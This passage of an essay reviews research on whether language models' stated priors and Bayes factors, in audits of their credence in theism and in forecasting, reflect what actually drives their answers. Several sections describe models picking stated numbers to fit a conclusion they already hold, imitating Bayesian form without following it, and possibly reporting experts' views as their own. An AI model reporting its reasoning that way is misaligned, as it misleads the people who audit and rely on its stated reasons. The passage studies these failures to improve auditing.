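They also tried something closer to an audit, asking the model in a fresh conversation to score each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was. The top-scoring attribute matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time, so itemised scores were no more informative than a one-word answer. The scores did vary less when the researchers reordered the prompt or repeated the question. But an auditor who gets the same Bayes factors ten times shouldn't take that as evidence that those factors drive the answer.

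A model's probability estimates may also conflict with its moral judgments. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot of a plane and updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After some filler questions, they rated the fairness of a person who said that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. Claude gave the lowest possible score all 840 times. GPT-4o's typical score was 2 out of 7, while people typically gave 3 or 4.

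The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it sounds, because in an earlier experiment the models nearly always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If that figure is right, anyone who performs surgery is a doctor, man or woman, and the person the models condemned had made a mistake. The comparison still suggests a useful check. If a model calculates a 60% probability of theism, an auditor could ask it in a separate conversation to assess someone who reached 60% by the same steps. If the model calls that person credulous, its calculation isn't guiding its judgement.

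Those zeros also show how an extreme likelihood can hide the role of the prior. If nurses never perform surgery, the posterior is 100% whether the prior is 0.67 or 0.1, so changing the prior would have no effect even in a perfectly faithful model. In the same experiment, when Claude gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%, as its own numbers implied. When it gave them last, its posteriors were typically 95%. Stating the likelihoods first therefore seems to have influenced the answer.

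### Reaching a credence without asking for it

Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to try to bypass its statements about its own credences, but Hofweber and colleagues concede that the words that count as assent may depend on the question. For example, "In a sense, yes" could be a real answer to whether God exists but an evasion if the question is whether it is raining.

Another method infers the prior from a chain of answers. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 78, they picked a new age at random between 1 and 78 and asked about a man of that age. They repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. If a model draws each answer at random from its posterior, the answers eventually follow its prior, whatever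 age the chain began with.

The recovered priors resembled people's for several everyday quantities, such as film lengths and baking times. The method also works for events that models may decline to speculate about. For example, GPT-4's median date for superhuman AI was 2042.

A researcher could apply this method to the earlier example of a model with a prior of 20% for theism, which should fall to about 2% in a world with suffering and rise to about 32% in a world without it. The researcher describes one of these worlds and asks the model to pick a hypothesis. The researcher then uses the likelihood of suffering under that hypothesis (0.05 for theism, 0.5 for naturalism) to decide at random whether the next world contains suffering, and repeats the process. Over a long chain, a model that followed Bayes' rule would pick theism 20% of the time, matching its prior.

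This method depends on the model choosing at random in proportion to its credences. A model that always picked the more probable hypothesis would choose naturalism every time, and the researcher would wrongly infer a prior of zero for the alternative. Zhu and Griffiths say their method's key assumption is that models behave approximately like Bayesian reasoners. The researcher also needs likelihoods for suffering, and if these come from the model's own statements, the method still relies on self-report.

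A third approach measures how firmly a model holds a belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* considers the other statements a model doesn't reject, and defines the belief's stability as the share of them that the model can take as given while its credence in the belief stays above a threshold. Two models could both give theism a credence of 0.11, even if one would abandon its disbelief after almost any new consideration and the other after almost none.

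The researchers used probes to estimate these probabilities in 12 models, for statements about city locations, medicines and word definitions. They then matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a user challenge each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11, so the evidence is weaker than the first count suggests.

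The paper presents its numbers as estimates from internal representations, not direct observations of a unique credence. The size of the stability scores also depends on the method. A probe trained on sentences about the locations of cities might respond to something quite different in a sentence about God.

Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In the grid task, Okcu and colleagues could very reliably read some facts about the model's situation from its activations, but editing those activations gave them little control over its moves. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

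### Testing an audit about God

The direct test is to change one part of an audit and see whether the conclusion changes as the stated calculation implies. The invented audit, for example, has a prior of 0.2, a factor of 5 in favour of theism for fine-tuning and a factor of 10 against it for suffering.

| Change to the audit | Probability of theism implied by the stated numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
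| Prior raised to 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Prior lowered to 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning removed | 0.02 |
| Suffering removed | 0.56 |

A researcher can compare the actual movement with the implied one in log odds:

$$\text{response} = \frac{\text{observed change in log odds}}{\text{implied change in log odds}}$$

A response of 1 means that the conclusion moves exactly as the calculation requires, and a response of 0 means that changing the number has no effect. If raising the prior to 0.5 moved the model's conclusion from 0.11 to only 0.15, the response would be about 0.25.

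Nobody appears to have published this test for theism. Guan's experiment with the two river forecasters is the closest in subject. When Claude Sonnet answered as a resident of a village where spirits exist, an endorsement from the better forecaster raised its credence in a spiritual explanation by 2.0 points more than one from the worse forecaster. That gap grew to 20.8 points when the better forecaster credited a river spirit, rather than a measuring post, for the forecasts. Claude's credence without an endorsement was about 43% in both cases, so the larger gap came from the forecaster's account of the method. But the experiment included no stated calculation to compare these changes with.

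By contrast, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model that estimates whether various systems are conscious. The model explicitly applies Bayes' rule, so its prior influences its posterior by design. Changing the prior changed the posteriors a great deal, though the systems' ranking generally stayed the same.

A language model could pass the test for theism just by multiplying the prior of 0.5 by the two factors it is given, which would show only that it can do arithmetic. The researcher therefore needs a second measure of the model's conclusion that doesn't involve calculating the product, such as which hypothesis it favours when it next writes an essay on the subject. A number can also influence an answer just by appearing near the question, so the researcher should show a control group the same 0.5 in an irrelevant sentence.

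Removing an argument is harder than changing a number, because telling a model to ignore suffering doesn't erase what it learned about suffering in training. A better option is to add a hypothetical discovery, such as a deeper law of physics that makes life-permitting constants almost inevitable. If the model lowers its factor for fine-tuning from 5 to 1 in response, its credence should fall from 0.11 to about 0.02.

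A simpler check requires no edits. The auditor runs the audit many times in fresh conversations and looks at how the inputs vary together. Suppose the prior is 0.5 in one run, 0.2 in another and 0.01 in a third, while the combined factors are 1/8, 1/2 and 12. All three runs end at about 0.11. If the prior were helping to determine the conclusion, the conclusion should vary with it. When the factors change just enough to cancel each change in the prior, the most likely explanation is that the model started with 0.11 and chose the other numbers to fit.

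## Whether stating priors improves accuracy where answers can be checked

Even if a model makes up its prior on the spot, stating it might improve the answer. Researchers have tested this on elections, prices and other events whose outcomes became known, though nobody can test it on the existence of God. The results are mostly discouraging for models from 2024 and mixed for newer ones.

### Thirty-eight prompts

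Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to December 2024, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of the year. They used four models without built-in reasoning, all of which had finished training before the outcomes were known: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt requested only a percentage, and the other 37 added to it or reworded it.

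The prompt most like a credence audit told the model to use Bayesian reasoning: "Start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge". The model then had to give an updated probability after each new piece of information and finish with a posterior. It never had to state a Bayes factor, so the prompt was looser than a full audit.

The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the Brier score relative to the control. Positive numbers mean worse forecasts. The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, and the simpler analysis did not. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts tested.

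| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Your Brier score will be computed | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose five answers, then pick the best | +0.033* | +0.028* |

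A loss of 0.030 is large for these models, whose average scores across all the prompts were between 0.208 and 0.227. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the Bayesian prompt removed most of their advantage over that baseline.

It also made them bolder. Their forecasts were 19.9 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the control. To see what this cost, let d be a forecast minus 0.5. The squared error is then

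$$0.25 + d^2 - d \quad\text{if the event happens,}\qquad 0.25 + d^2 + d \quad\text{if it does not}$$

The d² term is a penalty for moving away from 50% in either direction, and the last term offsets it only if the forecasts lean the right way often enough. The published averages and standard deviations give a mean d² of about 0.036 with the control and 0.063 with the Bayesian prompt. That increase of 0.027 is about the size of the whole loss of accuracy, so the models became more confident without getting any better at telling which events would happen. Step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50%, to an average distance of 17.2 points, but didn't make them less accurate.

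Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without reasoning that way. Another possible explanation is that the models counted the same evidence twice. They could not search for news, so any "new" information came from their own memory and may already have influenced the prior. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The two prompts about base rates did best, but their benefit was significant only in the simpler analysis. A second study tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Asking for both the base rate and step-by-step reasoning made no difference in the main analysis.

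One prompt in the second study, originally written by a superforecaster, asked for conditional odds. The model gave its odds for the event, listed two or three related statements, gave new odds assuming each was true, and then gave final odds. This worsened the Brier score by 0.023 in the main analysis and by 0.016 in the simpler analysis, where the change was not significant after correction. The prompt is incomplete because it doesn't ask how probable the related statements are. An audit that asked how likely suffering is under theism, without asking for a prior for theism, would be incomplete in a similar way.

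People can also learn to give better-looking reasons without becoming more accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined forecasters trained in probability, including the use of base rates. Their written explanations used the techniques they had been taught, but the training did not reliably improve accuracy in that sample.

### Newer models

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that reasoning models now do the arithmetic of updating almost exactly when a problem supplies the numbers, so the Bayesian prompt might no longer do as much harm. Nobody appears to have directly repeated Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), in which Murphy built a forecasting system that searches the web in several steps.

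Murphy reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% earns 50.

In one experiment, Murphy compared a model's own judgement with an explicit Bayesian calculation, using the same 80 questions and search results. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate request, if it were not. The ratio of the two ratings served as a rough Bayes factor. The best version of the calculation scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the system's running estimate by judgement and 63.1 for forecasts that ignored the search results.

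Murphy got even that result only after weakening the factors by raising each to a power below 1. The best version used a power of 0.35, which turns a factor of 10 into about 2.2. A version that rated each set of results without considering the earlier ones worked best with a power of 0.05, which turns 10 into about 1.1. Murphy chose these powers on the same 80 questions, so the calculation would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

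Murphy also tried asking the model directly for the logarithm of the ratio. The answers were inflated, often favoured the wrong side and always led to worse forecasts. This is the most worrying result for audits because they ask for Bayes factors in much the same way. A model that exaggerates every factor can reach a bad answer even if it multiplies them correctly.

A second experiment gives some support to writing credences down. At each step, the system recorded a probability, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. Murphy compared this system on about 400 questions with a version that kept only its search history. The record raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4 it lowered the index by 0.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the record contained more than a probability, the experiment can't show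 that the number itself helped. The notes may have led to better searches.

In one of Murphy's examples, a model estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, its estimate fell to 5%, then rose to 65% when it found the presidential order to rename the gulf. The estimate stayed there for several searches, then dropped to 28% as the model submitted its answer. The drop came from combining two pieces of information it already had, not from a new search result. Together, they suggested that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear in time. A strict calculation that updates only when new evidence arrives has no step for this kind of inference, and reflection on arguments about God consists largely of such inferences.

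A written record doesn't prevent overconfidence either. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities that two trained models recorded as they researched. One model became more accurate on all three sets of questions. The other model's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% on one set, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

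Even current models forecast poorly from memory. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 287 questions. Without search, the best model had a Brier Index of 55.0, only 5 points above the score for always answering 50%. Any prompt that encourages such a model to give more extreme probabilities is likely to make its forecasts less accurate unless it also helps the model recognise which forecasts deserve more confidence.

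### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the actual credence

Developers can train a model by rewarding accurate probabilities instead of asking it for a prior. This works only if the reward is highest, on average, when the model states the credence it actually has. A scoring rule with this property, such as the Brier score, is called proper.

Suppose a model's credence in a claim is p and it states q. By its own lights, the claim is true with probability p, so the squared error it should expect is

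$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model minimises its expected error by stating p.

Other penalties that seem just as fair encourage a model to exaggerate its confidence. The table shows the expected penalty for a model whose credence is 70%, using either the squared error or the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

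| Stated probability | Squared error | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model that is 70% confident in an answer does best by saying 70% if it is scored on squared error, but by claiming certainty if it is scored on the plain distance between its forecast and the outcome. One of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts had a similar flaw. It offered a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing at 50%. Taken literally, this pays for extreme forecasts whatever the outcome, and the models' forecasts did move a little further from 50%.

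Just telling a model about a proper scoring rule seems to do little. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, mentioning the Brier score had no significant effect. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* told models that squared error would determine their score. The probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the ordinary question. An experimenter can pay a person according to the rule, and training on the score changes the model itself, but it is hard to create a believable incentive for a model by mentioning a score in a prompt.

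### Evidence that training and full distributions help

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The training made them more accurate but worse calibrated. The assistants were also 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer, depending on the method of asking, when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it. To correct for this, an auditor could present a model's finished calculation as someone else's and ask how far to trust it.

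In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a version of the Brier score. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. The penalty is the average squared error of all the numbers it could have written, weighted by how likely it was to write each one. Li and colleagues prove that this penalty is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct.

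Training Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions reduced its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.48 to 0.04 on new questions from the same set. The improvement carried over only partly to four other sets, where the error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 on average and barely changed on one of them.

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, a method from Mehul Damani and colleagues, gives the model the reward

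$$r = y - (c-y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards calibration, so the model can't do well by giving a wrong answer with suitably low confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward in a slightly different form. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed, at 34.5% before and 35.8% after. Before training, the model had more than 70% confidence in 89% of its wrong answers. Afterwards, it had that much confidence in only 4% of them.

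Guo and colleagues found that this training sharpened a signal of confidence that the model already had. This is encouraging for sincerity, since the model learned to report something about its own state that its high stated confidence had previously obscured. But the signal was useful because it tracked whether the model's factual answers were right. Nobody knows whether a similar signal for theism would track anything except how often the training text affirmed theism.

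Training on outcomes can also make models mention base rates without being told to. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a measure of how often a model anchored its reasoning on a base rate rose from 0.09 to 0.50 after training, and its forecasts improved. This doesn't show that the base rates caused the improvement, because the training may have separately taught the model to forecast better and to talk like a good forecaster.

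Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, improved models' calibration without any training by asking them to list all the possible answers to a question and give them probabilities that add up to 1. On multiple-choice tests, GPT-4.1's Brier score improved from 0.263 when it gave one answer and a confidence to 0.163 when it gave the full distribution, while its accuracy stayed about the same. DeepSeek-V3's score improved from 0.264 to 0.178.

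Much of this improvement came from making the numbers add up. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.236, or 0.159 when the researchers rescaled its numbers themselves. For open-ended questions they added a "None of the above" option, and leaving it out made the scores worse. These results support the step in an audit where the model lists the rivals to theism and leaves room for explanations nobody has thought of. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the audit, because the models divided their confidence among answers without breaking it down into a prior and Bayes factors.

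### What could stand in for an outcome

Each of these improvements depends on an answer key. Theism has none, so researchers would need some substitute.

The first candidate is a set of scored questions about as hard as the question of God. If a model were well calibrated on those questions, its credence in theism might deserve some trust. But calibration on one subject is a poor guide to calibration on another. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored six models on 3,000 settled questions in nine subject areas. A single model's results differed more between subjects than the four Claude models differed from one another. It is also unclear what "as hard" means. Researchers usually measure difficulty by how often people or models get the answer wrong, which they can't do for theism. They could instead choose questions on which experts disagree, but they could score only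 the ones that were later settled, and those may differ from the ones that stay open.

Mathematical conjectures that were open for decades look more promising as test cases. Mathematicians had only indirect arguments for and against them, much as philosophers do for God's existence, until a proof settled the matter. A researcher could ask a model trained before the proof appeared for its credence in the conjecture.

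Few conjectures are suitable for this test, so it would detect only large errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 70% to each of 30 independent conjectures, the share that proved true could easily fall anywhere from about 54% to 86% by chance. Conjectures also differ from metaphysical questions in having a track record. A model can learn how often well-supported conjectures turn out to be true, and can look for related theorems and checked cases. It has no comparable record for whether God exists. A model could therefore be excellent at judging conjectures because it is good at mathematics, and still have no idea how to weigh suffering against fine-tuning as evidence about God.

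A third option is to score the model by how closely it agrees with experts. Someone would first have to choose the experts, and philosophers of religion might give a very different answer from physicists. The deeper problem is that the model would score best by predicting the experts' views instead of reporting its own. Suppose its credence in theism is 10%, but it expects 30% of a panel to believe in God. If the score is the squared gap between its answer and the view of a randomly chosen panel member, counted as 1 for belief and 0 for disbelief, its best answer is 30%. The scoring rule is still proper, but for the question of what the panel thinks. A model trained this way would learn to report the experts' opinion as its own, which is insincere even if the experts are right.

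Developers can test a model's consistency without knowing outcomes, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should train models to answer related questions consistently. But they would normally combine this with training on correct answers, because a model can pass a consistency test trivially. It could, for example, give theism 50% in every conversation, whatever the evidence. Outcomes would expose that strategy on forecasting questions, but nothing would expose it on theism.

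### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have assigned models to give audited or unaudited answers to a metaphysical question, but one would be fairly easy to run. Models would be asked for only the probability of theism in one group of conversations, a full audit in a second, and an equally long discussion without intermediate numbers in a third. The third group is needed because an audit might change the answer just by making the model write more. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecaster's confidence hardly depended on its written reasoning, so the three groups might give similar probabilities.

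The researchers could measure which group gave the most stable answers, which shifted most when the user claimed to be a Christian or an atheist, and whether the audit pushed credences away from 50%, as the Bayesian prompt did in forecasting. They could not determine which group was most accurate. If audited models gave theism 5% where the others gave 20%, no outcome would show whether they had reasoned better or only become more confident. The same models should therefore also answer forecasting questions in the same three formats. If the audit made their forecasts more confident and less accurate, a similar shift on theism would be hard to trust.
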